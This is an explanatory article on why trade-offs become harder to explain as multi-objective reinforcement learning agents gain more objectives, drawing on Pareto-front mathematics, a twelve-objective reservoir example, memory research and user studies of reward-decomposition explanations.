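# Explaining Trade-offs Among Many Objectives in Reinforcement Learning

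## What is there to explain when an agent has many objectives?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to pursue several goals at once, such as speed, safety and low energy use. The goals usually conflict, so most of the program's choices are trade-offs. The people who run it or live with the results may want to know which trade-off it made and why. With two goals, one sentence is often enough to explain this. Many real problems have more than two, and a list of a dozen gains and losses is much harder to turn into a useful explanation.

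### From one reward to several

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single goal. The learner, or agent, observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a number (the reward) and a new state. Over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can in the long run. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes two measures of how good a state or an action is. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. An action value is the total it can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that always takes the action with the highest action value already has a reason of sorts for every choice, though the reason is only a number.

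The multi-objective version changes only the reward, which becomes a list. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines an environment that returns *d* numbers at each step, one for each objective, where *d* is at least two. A standard test case is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with one reward for speed and another for saving energy. Long leaps are faster than short strides but use more energy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leap earns the reward vector (5, 1) and the short stride after it earns (2, 3).

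Adding up these vectors over time gives the value vector of a policy:

V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Speed and energy rewards are added separately, so with γ = 0.9, the leap and the stride together come to (5 + 0.9 × 2, 1 + 0.9 × 3), or (6.8, 3.7).

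*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports measured totals for a HalfCheetah agent that takes the user's priorities as an input and behaves differently for each setting, so each setting amounts to a separate policy. The agent collected about (1033, 2417) when the setting favoured energy and about (2442, 1741) when it favoured speed. Neither result is better overall, since each is higher on one objective and lower on the other. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a study of how to select among such policies, describes value vectors as giving only a partial order. This means that one policy is clearly better in some pairs, but in others neither is better until somebody decides how much each objective matters.

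### Weights, dominance and the Pareto front

The usual way to decide is scalarisation, which turns a value vector into one number, most often a weighted sum. The user supplies a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers that add up to one, and the method multiplies each objective's value by its weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.25 for speed and 0.75 for energy, the first HalfCheetah policy scores about 2071 and the second about 1916. With the weights reversed, they score about 1379 and 2267, so the second policy wins.

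Saying that a robot runs fast because the user gave speed a weight of 0.75 is not enough to explain its behaviour, because the effect of a weight is hard to foresee. Hayes and colleagues warn that the relation between weights and outcomes may well be non-linear, so doubling the weight on electricity output need not double the electricity. For example, *TREX* reports that raising the weight on speed from 0.25 to 0.75 multiplied the speed total by about 2.4 for HalfCheetah and by about 4.5 for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot.

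One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Checking this requires no weights. Rajapakse and colleagues also trained a smaller network to imitate their speed-favouring HalfCheetah agent, and the imitation collected about (2423, 1718). The original, at (2442, 1741), narrowly dominates it, so the original is the better choice whatever weights a user has in mind. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that no other available policy dominates. Neither of the two original HalfCheetah policies described above dominates the other, so both would be on the front if they were the only policies available.

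Some policies on the Pareto front are not optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. The first holds only one mineral, the second holds only another, and the third holds a little of both. With invented yields of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), no site dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. Yet for any pair of weights that sum to 1, one of the first two sites scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4. An owner may still reasonably prefer the third site, perhaps to satisfy clients who want different minerals. No choice of weights makes that site the best option, so weights alone cannot explain the preference.

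### What a single number hides

Scalarisation makes decisions harder to explain, even when the weights suit the user. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has destroyed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has learned only one combined value, it can answer that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451, which is unhelpful. With a separate value for each objective, it could answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5 per cent.

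The owner can dispute the second answer in two ways. The robot may have overestimated the danger to the dog, which would be an error in one objective's value that better learning could fix. Or the estimate may be right, but saving the vase was worth such a small risk of a harmless bump. That would be an error in how the robot weighs its objectives, and more training on the same rewards would not fix it. The owner can't tell from the single number 3.451 which error the robot made.

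The vase and the dog are only two concerns, but some problems involve more. Hayes and colleagues also describe water reservoirs, where the same dam gates must serve the competing demands of irrigation, flood protection on the shore, flood protection downstream, hydropower and navigation. They cite a discussion of some seventeen objectives in the purchase of one tank. Learning is also difficult in settings like these. Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, modelled the management of the Nile basin and found that specialised water-management methods outperformed the leading multi-objective learning algorithms.

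### A reservoir with twelve objectives

An example with invented numbers helps show what an explanation has to convey when an agent has twelve objectives. The agent runs a reservoir and must choose, on a particular day, between releasing water and holding it. The objectives have equal weight and are measured in the same unit. Each figure in the table is the action value of releasing minus the action value of holding. Higher values are better on every objective, so a positive figure for "town flooding" means that releasing water protects the town better than holding it.

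| Objective | Release minus hold |
|---|---|
| Town flooding | +6 |
| Dam safety | +4 |
| Farmland flooding | +3 |
| City water | −5 |
| Irrigation | −3 |
| Industry | −1 |
| Power this month | +5 |
| Power next season | −4 |
| Grid stability | −1 |
| Fish migration | +2 |
| Wetland | +1 |
| Water temperature | −2 |
| **Total** | **+5** |

The agent releases the water. Six objectives gain a total of 21 units and six lose a total of 16, which leaves +5. (Giving each objective a weight of one twelfth, so that the weights add up to one, would shrink the total to 5/12 but leave the choice the same, so the plain total is easier to work with.) The total is correct but, like the robot's 3.451, not very informative. The full table holds everything that went into the comparison, but a reader has to work through twelve rows to find out that the decision was fairly close, that much of the loss falls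 on the city's water supply, and that this month's gain in power nearly disappears next season.

A common unit for all the objectives may not exist in practice. Roijers and colleagues describe a railway line that would spoil a beautiful view, where a planner may be unable to put a figure on the loss. The same difficulty would arise for a wetland. The example in this section assumes a common unit to set this problem aside, so any remaining difficulty in explaining the decision comes from the number of objectives and the pattern of gains and losses among them.

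### One action, one policy or a set of policies

Different people would ask different questions about this reservoir. A farmer short of irrigation water wants to know why the agent opened the gates today, which is a question about one action. A regulator may care more about whether the agent regularly puts flood protection ahead of the city's supply, and under what conditions it stops doing so, which is a question about the whole policy. A river authority that has not yet installed an agent must choose among several policies, so it needs to know what it would give up by choosing one over another.

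Researchers call an explanation of a single choice local and an explanation of the whole policy global. The table above is local because it covers only two actions in one state, so a reader could not learn from it what the agent does in a dry August. A global explanation such as "The agent usually protects the town first" may be true and useful to the regulator, but it does not show the farmer why today's release was worth the loss of irrigation water.

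Saulières surveyed explainable reinforcement learning in general, where agents usually have a single reward, and counted 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain actions, and 13 that explain particular sequences of behaviour. Only eight of the works on actions use reward decomposition, which learns a separate action value for each objective. A table like the reservoir's requires these separate values. Many of the other works identify the features of the state that influenced a choice. Baier, Keane and colleagues object in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that knowing these features does not reveal how an action serves the agent's long-term aim. They also list multiple objectives among the things that make a policy harder to communicate.

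*TREX* is an attempt to answer the regulator's kind of question, for one setting of the weights at a time. Rajapakse and colleagues record the agent's behaviour, cut the recordings into pieces of twenty steps, and group similar pieces with a clustering algorithm. They then train one imitation of the agent on all the pieces and further imitations that each leave out one cluster, and compare the rewards the imitations collect. With equal weights on speed and energy, leaving out one HalfCheetah cluster raised the speed total by 34 per cent and lowered the energy-saving total by 15 per cent. Video of that cluster showed small, slow hops. So the hops saved energy but reduced speed, and a person can understand that without seeing any action values. The method depends on a good imitation, and at equal weights the imitation trained on all the pieces collected about 10 per cent less speed reward than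 the original agent.

The river authority's question arises instead in what Roijers and colleagues call the decision support scenario. The users cannot state their weights, or they are a committee whose members disagree, so the algorithm discards the policies that nobody should want and presents the rest. The reasoning comes from decision analysis, where it is well known that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among real alternatives. The users' choice therefore depends heavily on how the policies are presented. A value vector fully describes what a policy is expected to achieve, but with twelve objectives it contains twelve numbers, and the Pareto front tends to grow as objectives are added.

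### Whether explanations can scale

The question of what happens to explanations as objectives multiply is recent. Juan Rosero raised it in 2025 in *Explainable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral research plan from Trinity College Dublin. The third of the plan's six research questions is whether explanation methods can scale to "high-dimensional objective spaces", where the trade-offs become increasingly complex. In a one-sentence answer, Rosero suggests exploring "hierarchical or modular approaches". A hierarchical explanation might arrange the objectives in groups, and a modular one might rely on an agent made of separate parts, but the plan does not specify either and offers no method or experiment. The other five questions cover topics such as changing preferences, causal explanations and the lack of benchmarks.

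Rosero was also working on a position paper about gaps in the field. *TREX*, which Rosero co-wrote, cites a 2025 work by Rosero and Ivana Dusparic, *Explainable multi-objective reinforcement learning: challenges and considerations*, to support its statement that few methods exist for explaining multi-objective agents.

All three simulated robots in *TREX* have exactly two objectives, and its main score measures how far removing a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other. Rajapakse and colleagues remark that the score can be extended to more objectives "in a combinatorial manner", but they do not carry out the calculation. With two objectives, a user can easily understand a weighting of (0.75, 0.25) and guess roughly what moving it to (0.5, 0.5) will do. With the reservoir's twelve objectives, the user would have to set twelve weights that add up to one, and raising any of them would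 mean lowering at least one other.

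## How fast do trade-offs multiply as objectives are added?

When an agent goes from two objectives to twelve, some of the things that make it hard to explain grow much more than sixfold. The table gives five counts for two, three and twelve objectives. The second and third rows assume that the objectives are independent, so a policy's value on one doesn't help predict its value on another. Real objectives are rarely independent, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

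| Quantity | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 12 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objectives | 1 | 3 | 66 |
| Chance that one of two random value vectors dominates the other | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,048 |
| Undominated vectors among 1,000 random ones, on average | 7.5 | 29 | 902 |
| Weight vectors in steps of one tenth | 11 | 66 | 352,716 |
| Independent exchange rates at a smooth point of the front | 1 | 2 | 11 |

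The last row grows by only one with each new objective, and it is the best reason to think that explanations might keep up.

### Pairs and dominance

A trade-off needs at least two objectives, one that gains and one that loses. Each of the d objectives can pair with d − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs. The reservoir's twelve objectives form 66 pairs, from town flooding against city water to wetland against grid stability. Describing the trade-offs pair by pair would take more than five times the length of the twelve-row table of gains and losses.

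Dominance is the one case that involves no trade-off. If releasing water were better than holding it on every objective, the agent could say so in one sentence, however many objectives there were. Such cases quickly become rare as objectives are added. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability that one of two random options dominates the other, ignoring ties. Each objective favours the first option with probability 1/2, so the first option wins on all d objectives with probability 2^(−d). The second option has the same chance, which makes 2^(1−d) in total. In the reservoir example, each of the twelve rows can be plus or minus, which gives 4,096 possible patterns of signs, and only all plus and all minus are free of trade-offs. The share of random comparisons that the agent can explain in one sentence therefore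 falls from half with two objectives to 1 in 2,048 with twelve, so it has to justify a loss nearly every time someone asks "why not the other option?"

### How many policies are left to choose from

Somebody choosing among many policies will want to discard the dominated ones first. Let U(d, n) be the average number of undominated vectors among n random ones. With a single objective only the best vector survives, so U(1, n) = 1. For more objectives, Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a recursion for the chance that a vector is undominated. Multiplied by n, it becomes:

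U(d, n) = U(d−1, 1)/1 + U(d−1, 2)/2 + … + U(d−1, n)/n

To see why, we can rank the vectors from best to worst on the last objective. Only the u − 1 vectors ranked above the vector in place u can dominate it, and one of them must also beat it on all the other d − 1 objectives. Because the objectives are independent, a vector's rank doesn't affect its values on the others. Its chance of being undominated is therefore the same as for any one of u random vectors with d − 1 objectives, which is U(d−1, u)/u. Adding up these chances over all ranks gives the formula.

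For two objectives and 1,000 vectors, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5. Another round gives about 29 for three objectives, and nine more rounds give about 902 for twelve. So discarding dominated policies reduces a thousand candidates to a handful with two objectives, but removes fewer than a hundred with twelve.

A union bound gives a rough check on the figure for twelve objectives without the recursion. *From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected number of ordered pairs in which one vector lies below the other on every objective as n(n − 1)/2^d. For 1,000 vectors and twelve objectives, this is about 244. Every dominated vector is the lower member of at least one such pair, so on average at most 244 vectors are dominated and at least 756, just over three quarters, survive. The bound falls short of 902 because it counts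 a vector more than once when several others dominate it.

A well-known approximation can greatly underestimate the number of undominated vectors when there are many objectives. As the number of vectors n grows while the number of objectives d stays fixed, U(d, n) approaches (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 vectors, this formula gives tolerable estimates of 6.9 at two objectives and 24 at three, but it gives only 43 at twelve, where nearly all the vectors are undominated. The formula is correct in the limit, but a thousand vectors are far too few for it to apply with twelve objectives. Jacobovic and Zuk show that the behaviour changes around d = ln n: as n grows, the chance that a given vector is undominated tends to zero if d stays clearly below ln n and to one if d stays clearly above it. For 1,000 vectors ln n is 6.9, so twelve objectives are well past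 the change, and it would take about 163,000 vectors for ln n to reach twelve.

With slightly more objectives, dominated vectors disappear almost completely. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) places this second threshold at about 2.885 ln n objectives for n vectors. For a thousand vectors, that is about twenty objectives, and the average number of dominated vectors is then below one.

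Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in artificial optimisation problems whose candidate solutions are strings of ten bits. Fewer than 5 per cent of the candidates were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and more than 99 per cent with twenty. The recursion's figure for seven independent objectives and 1,000 vectors is fairly close, at 40 per cent.

The growth is slower, but still clear, in an experiment with trained agents. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) had agents plan a transport line through the Chinese city of Xi'an. They grouped the city's districts by house price and treated the travel demand met for each group as one objective, so they could vary the number of objectives from two to ten. One standard algorithm, which trains a single network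 to aim for whatever combination of returns the user requests, found fewer than ten undominated policies with up to three objectives and more than sixty with ten. It ran for at most 30,000 training steps, so the true front may be much larger.

### A grid of weights

A user who is unsure about the weights could try a range of them and watch what changes. With two objectives and steps of one tenth, there are eleven weight vectors: (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9), ..., (1, 0). With d objectives, there are (d + 9)!/(10! (d − 1)!) ways to divide the ten tenths among them. For twelve objectives, that is 352,716 weight vectors, and looking at each result for ten seconds would take about 980 hours.

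Even this grid is too coarse. With weights in steps of one tenth, every vector gives zero weight to at least two of the twelve objectives, so the grid leaves out the equal weighting from the reservoir example. Steps of one twelfth would include it but raise the number of vectors to 1,352,078, and the equal weighting would still be the only one that gave all twelve objectives any weight.

Researchers use such grids to test agents that take the user's weights as input. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *GraphAllocBench* for a simulated city that has to allocate its resources, and they note that the number of weight vectors grows combinatorially with the number of objectives. Many neighbouring weight vectors may lead to the same policy, so there can be far fewer different behaviours than grid points. But nobody knows in advance which points are redundant, and explanations of the form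 "with other weights, the agent would have done this" can cover only a small sample of the grid points.

### Eleven exchange rates instead of 66

A long list of policies can have simple trade-offs. Michailidis and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which just two objectives produce an enormous front. A small version of it has ten decisions in a row. The first gives one point to either objective, the second gives two points, the third four, and so on up to 512. There are 1,024 ways to decide, each of them divides the same 1,023 points differently, and none dominates another. But the trade-off is the same across the whole front, because every point gained for one objective is a point lost for the other.

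The same idea works for more objectives, at least locally. Suppose that a front has so many policies that it forms a smooth surface. Close to any one policy the surface is almost flat, so small moves along it obey a single equation:

a₁Δ₁ + a₂Δ₂ + … + a_dΔ_d = 0

Here Δ₁ is the change in the first objective, Δ₂ the change in the second, and so on. The a's are positive numbers that depend on the slope of the surface at that point. If only objectives i and j change, gaining one unit of i means losing aᵢ/aⱼ units of j, and this ratio is their exchange rate. Doubling all the a's leaves every ratio the same, so d − 1 rates are enough to fix all the others. Likewise, anyone who knows the dollar price of eleven other currencies can calculate all 66 rates among the twelve. On the reservoir's front, if one unit of city water trades for two units of this month's power, and one unit of power trades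 for three units of wetland, then one unit of city water must trade for six units of wetland.

If an agent maximises a weighted sum, its weights already determine these rates. At its best policy, no small move along the surface can raise the sum, so the weights must be proportional to the a's, and the exchange rate between objectives i and j is wᵢ/wⱼ. With the reservoir's equal weights, all 66 rates are one to one.

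Adding objectives also affects how many questions an agent has to ask its users. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the number of weights grows linearly with the number of objectives, but the number of questions grows quadratically in some methods because they ask the user to compare every pair. With twelve objectives, these methods ask 66 questions. If the answers were perfectly consistent, eleven well-chosen ones would determine the other 55, so the extra answers are useful only for catching mistakes.

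Exchange rates describe only small changes around one policy, which limits them as explanations. Opening a dam's gates may be a large change, and the rates vary along a curved front. Many fronts are also not smooth. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes the front for an environment with finitely many states and actions when the user may also mix policies, for instance by picking one at random before each run. The front then consists of flat pieces, and the unmixed policies that are best for some weights sit at the corners where the pieces meet.

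At a corner, the trade-off implied by the weights can differ from the trade-offs actually available. Suppose the only available policies were the two HalfCheetah policies with speed and energy totals of (1033, 2417) and (2442, 1741). By mixing them, a user would lose about 0.48 energy points for each speed point gained, so any speed weight below about 0.32 leads to the energy-saving policy. At a weight of 0.25, for example, a speed point is worth only a third of an energy point. A good explanation of a policy at a corner needs to give both how much energy a speed point is worth under the weights and how much energy would actually be lost to gain it.

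### When objectives move together

Correlation between objectives greatly changes the counts for random vectors. Allmendinger and colleagues note that positive correlation makes dominance more likely and negative correlation makes it less likely. A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that the difference between two policies on each of twelve objectives is the sum of a shared part, which reflects how much better one policy is overall, and a separate part for that objective. All thirteen parts are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero, so the correlation between any two objectives is only 0.5. The first policy is better on every objective when the shared part, with its sign reversed, is lower than all twelve separate parts. Reversing the sign doesn't change the distribution, so each of the thirteen numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, and the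 chance is 1/13. The second policy has the same chance, so one dominates the other in 2 cases out of 13, compared with 1 in 2,048 for independent objectives.

Zintgraf and colleagues worked with the city of Amsterdam to simulate two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of its busiest areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls. The eleven objectives covered delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of road user. The union bound implies that if the objectives had been independent, at least 224 settings would have been undominated on average, but only 75 were. A smaller number is expected because a long queue usually means a long delay, and some settings are probably bad for almost everyone.

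*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) argues that correlations between objectives are common in practice and make it possible to work with fewer objectives. But correlations can also be negative. When groups of residents compete for the same transport line, a gain for one is often a loss for another, and dominance is then even rarer than the random model predicts. Objectives that are positively correlated across all possible policies can also still conflict among the best ones. Removing the settings that were bad for everyone left the Amsterdam planners with 75, among which every improvement on one objective came at the expense of another.

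### Drawing twelve objectives on a flat page

With two objectives, a front is easy to draw. Each policy is a dot, and a dot above and to the right of another dominates it. Three objectives can still be shown in a 3D plot. With more than three, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, reducing the objectives to two or three dimensions loses information about which policies dominate which. For example, if two policies score (5, 5, 1) and (4, 4, 2), a plot of the first two objectives makes the first policy look better in every way, although it is worse on the third. Plotting each pair of objectives separately avoids this loss, but twelve objectives need 66 plots, and the reader has to find the same policy in each one.

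Parallel coordinates are a common alternative. The plot has one vertical axis for each objective, set side by side, and each policy is a line that crosses every axis at the height of its value. A reader can follow the line across all twelve values to see where the policy is strong or weak. If one line never runs below another and is higher somewhere, its policy dominates the other. If many lines cross between two neighbouring axes, policies that do well on one of these objectives tend to do badly on the other. The plots also show clearly how varied a set of policies is. Michailidis and colleagues use them to show how the set widens when they relax a requirement that all groups benefit fairly.

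The order of the axes determines which trade-offs are easy to see. Twelve axes have only eleven pairs of neighbours, so 55 of the 66 pairs are hard to compare. If the reservoir's axes followed the order of its table, this month's power would be next to next season's, and the conflict between them would be obvious. Town flooding and city water would be three axes apart, even though the release's largest gain and largest loss are on those two axes. To see every pair side by side, a reader would need six plots with well-chosen axis orders.

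The scales can also mislead, because each axis often runs from the worst to the best value in the set, and a line may drop from top to bottom over a difference too small to matter. The plot does not show the weights, so the reader cannot tell which drops were important to the agent. With sixty or more policies, the lines cover one another. Colouring or filtering them helps, but somebody still has to choose which ones to highlight, and that choice is a large part of explaining the trade-off.

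### How many objectives researchers have tried

Most research stays well below twelve objectives. Park and Sung write that most benchmarks for multi-objective reinforcement learning have two to four objectives and that few simulated environments have more, although their own experiments include one with sixteen. The benchmark of Jiang and colleagues, designed partly to test larger problems, includes tasks with five. Michailidis and colleagues tested up to ten objectives, but they stopped testing one existing algorithm at six because its running time was growing too quickly. Beyond seven objectives, the network that aims for requested returns fell sharply on a standard measure of how much of the objective space a set of policies covers.

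In 2021, Hayes and colleagues reviewed the field and found "only minimal work" on problems with four or more objectives. They gave the Amsterdam traffic study as one of three examples. That study tested whether people could choose among the results. It did not test learning with eleven objectives, because the 256 settings came from a traffic simulator and no agent had to discover them.

Two experts from the city searched the 75 remaining settings for the one they liked best. In one version, they compared the best setting so far with one new setting at a time. In the other, they kept a ranked list and inserted each new setting where it belonged. Both experts were satisfied after 20 to 22 pairwise comparisons and after 8 to 12 rounds of ranking, and both preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs.

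## How many objectives can a person follow?

The two Amsterdam experts could pick a favourite among traffic settings that differed on eleven objectives, but they did not have to work out why an agent had made a choice or predict what it would do next. The main experiments on this understanding of an agent's behaviour used agents with only three to six objectives.

### Six objectives in a strategy game

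*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test with 124 people at Oregon State University. The test excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, though most participants had experience with strategy games.

The researchers built a simple strategy game. On each map, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points when it or its friends were harmed. The six reward types covered damage to, and destruction of, enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The agent learned a separate action value for each type and attacked the quadrant with the highest total.

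Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they first predicted which object it would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with the explanation for their group:

- The control group saw only the action and the score.
- A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affected the agent's values.
- A third group saw reward bars, with one bar per reward type for each possible attack, or 24 bars for four attacks.
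- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score.

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (F(1,59) = 8.369, p = .005). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who did not (F(1,122) = 6.454, p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (F(1,122) = 3.001, p = .0858). The bars probably helped, but part of their apparent advantage may come from people who also had the maps.

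The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's values. They predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when the agent was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these values while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units, and the values still accounted for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Its behaviour looked normal because it attacked friends only when it had no other option. Eight of the participants who saw the bars noticed the flaw, a small share of that group, and no one without the bars did.

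Saliency maps helped people notice other patterns in the agent's behavior. Fifteen participants mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, for instance by launching suicidal attacks, and ten of those fifteen had seen the maps.

### Too much to read

Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and at three of these the people with both explanations predicted worst while the control group predicted best. At one decision, a participant with both explanations wrote that "it was confusing all around to figure out the main factor", while some people in the control group correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health.

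The combined explanation also took a lot of time. Anderson and colleagues found that, at every decision, the group with both maps and bars took longer than the control group's average time plus the extra time people spent with maps alone and with bars alone. The combined group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, adds that this group had a disproportionately high mental load on a standard workload questionnaire.

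The agent had six reward types throughout the study, and the overload appeared when people received a second kind of explanation in addition to the bars. The study therefore doesn't show that six objectives are too many, or how people would cope with three or twelve bars per action.

Bars can also leave out what matters for a particular decision. At one point, every participant who saw only bars predicted the agent's choice wrongly. That choice seems to have depended on how much the agent attended to its own health, which the saliency maps showed but no bar represented.

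### Guessing an agent's priorities

People can learn an agent's priorities from reward bars when there are only a few objectives. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, with 127 and 159 participants after screening. In the first, agents drove on a highway with three objectives: changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane. In the second, agents played Pacman with four objectives: eating normal pills, eating power pills, eating ghosts and staying alive.

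The researchers trained agents with different priorities. For pairs of objectives, participants judged which one an agent gave higher priority, or whether it was indifferent between them. Some participants watched short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The scenes were either sampled at random from the agent's behaviour or chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks situations where the choice of action matters most.

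Adding bars to randomly sampled scenes improved participants' answers on the highway (p = .014) and in Pacman (p < .001). Without bars, choosing the scenes with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random helped only in Pacman (p = .002). With bars, it made no significant difference overall.

Even with only three objectives, people still had trouble telling similar priorities apart. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged it correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS scenes, 44 per cent with bars and random scenes, 26 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18 per cent with random videos. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 per cent.

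People were also poor judges of how well they had understood. On the highway, participants who saw bars answered more accurately but were no more confident or satisfied than the others. A designer who asked users only whether they liked an explanation would have missed this benefit.

Comparing the two experiments doesn't show the effect of a fourth objective, because the games and the charts differed too. The highway charts covered every possible action, but the Pacman charts covered only the one the agent chose. The task would also be much longer with the reservoir's twelve objectives, since it would require an answer for each of the 66 pairs.

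### Limits on memory

A famous estimate from 1956 was that people can keep about seven chunks in mind at once, where a chunk is a group of items remembered as one unit. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide variety of experiments and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks. Researchers still debate how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes.

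Longer lists seem to make people lose track of which item belongs where, more than forget the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. Someone who has just read the reservoir table might similarly remember a loss of five units but attach it to irrigation instead of the city's water.

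These limits matter less while the reader can look back at the table than when they are comparing explanations of several decisions or applying an old explanation to a new situation. Participants in the strategy game had to apply old explanations because they made each prediction before the new bars appeared.

### Limits on interacting variables

Another limit applies even when a person can see all the information. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, a release of cold water may harm fish in summer but not in winter. If the season matters only when the river is low, then temperature, season and river level form a three-way interaction, and nobody can judge the harm without considering all three together.

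For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford's team asked people to interpret graphs of interactions among variables, a task they chose because it is hard to split into smaller steps. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The team concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process together. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), by Halford, Wilson and Phillips, had already proposed measuring mental capacity by how many variables a person can relate to one another instead of by how many items they can hold.

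Halford's university reported that confidence fell along with performance (University of Queensland, 2005). Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify a task and so make the wrong decision. In the strategy game, the simple rule that the agent attacks the weakest enemy sometimes gave the right prediction, but it would fail whenever the agent had a reason to attack something else.

### Why twelve bars can be easier than three

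People can follow more than four bars, despite the limit of about four interacting variables, because the reservoir agent adds up its objectives. Each row of the table contributes the same amount whatever the other rows contain, so a reader can go down the list and keep a running total: 6, 10, 13, 8, 5, 4, 9, 5, 4, 6, 7, 5. At each step they need only the total so far and the next number. This is tedious, and a reader may well lose interest before the end, but they never have to consider twelve variables together.

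Weighing objectives becomes much harder when the value of one gain depends on another. Suppose the river authority cares about the wetland only once the city has enough water, but will accept a smaller city supply when the dam is in danger. The value of a gain for the wetland then depends on both city water and dam safety, so a person can't weigh the objectives by keeping a running total. Three bars that interact may be harder to weigh than twelve that can be added up.

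Predicting what an agent will do can involve interactions even if the agent only adds up its rewards. In the strategy game, the values behind the bars depended on factors such as the health of the agent and of the objects around it, which changed from one map to the next. A participant who understood every bar for the last attack still had to work out how the new situation would change them. This may be one reason the explanations improved people's descriptions of the agent but did not consistently improve their predictions.

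### Nineteen goals in one afternoon

A recent experiment went well beyond twelve objectives. It studied automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that meets given goals. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 possible goals, such as shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. There was not enough time to meet them all. Each goal was worth points, and participants could earn a bonus for getting close to the highest possible total.

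The program explained why goals were incompatible by listing minimal conflicts. These are sets of goals that no plan can meet together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest possible. The task had 224 minimal conflicts. Nineteen goals form only 171 pairs, so at least 53 of the conflicts involved three or more goals. A participant could not have found those by checking the goals two at a time.

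One group chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers from templates. The other could also type questions freely and received answers from a language model. Only 9 of 65 people in the first group and 10 of 66 in the second found the best combination within the 15 minutes allowed. The average scores were 20.5 and 20.8 out of 27, so most people still found a reasonable combination.

These results don't show that the explanations failed. There are 524,288 possible subsets of 19 goals, and a person who understood every answer could still run out of time before finding the best one. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. An earlier study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), tested about 100 people in each of three planning domains and found that people with explanations of this kind identified better trade-offs than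 people without them.

### Changing the number of objectives

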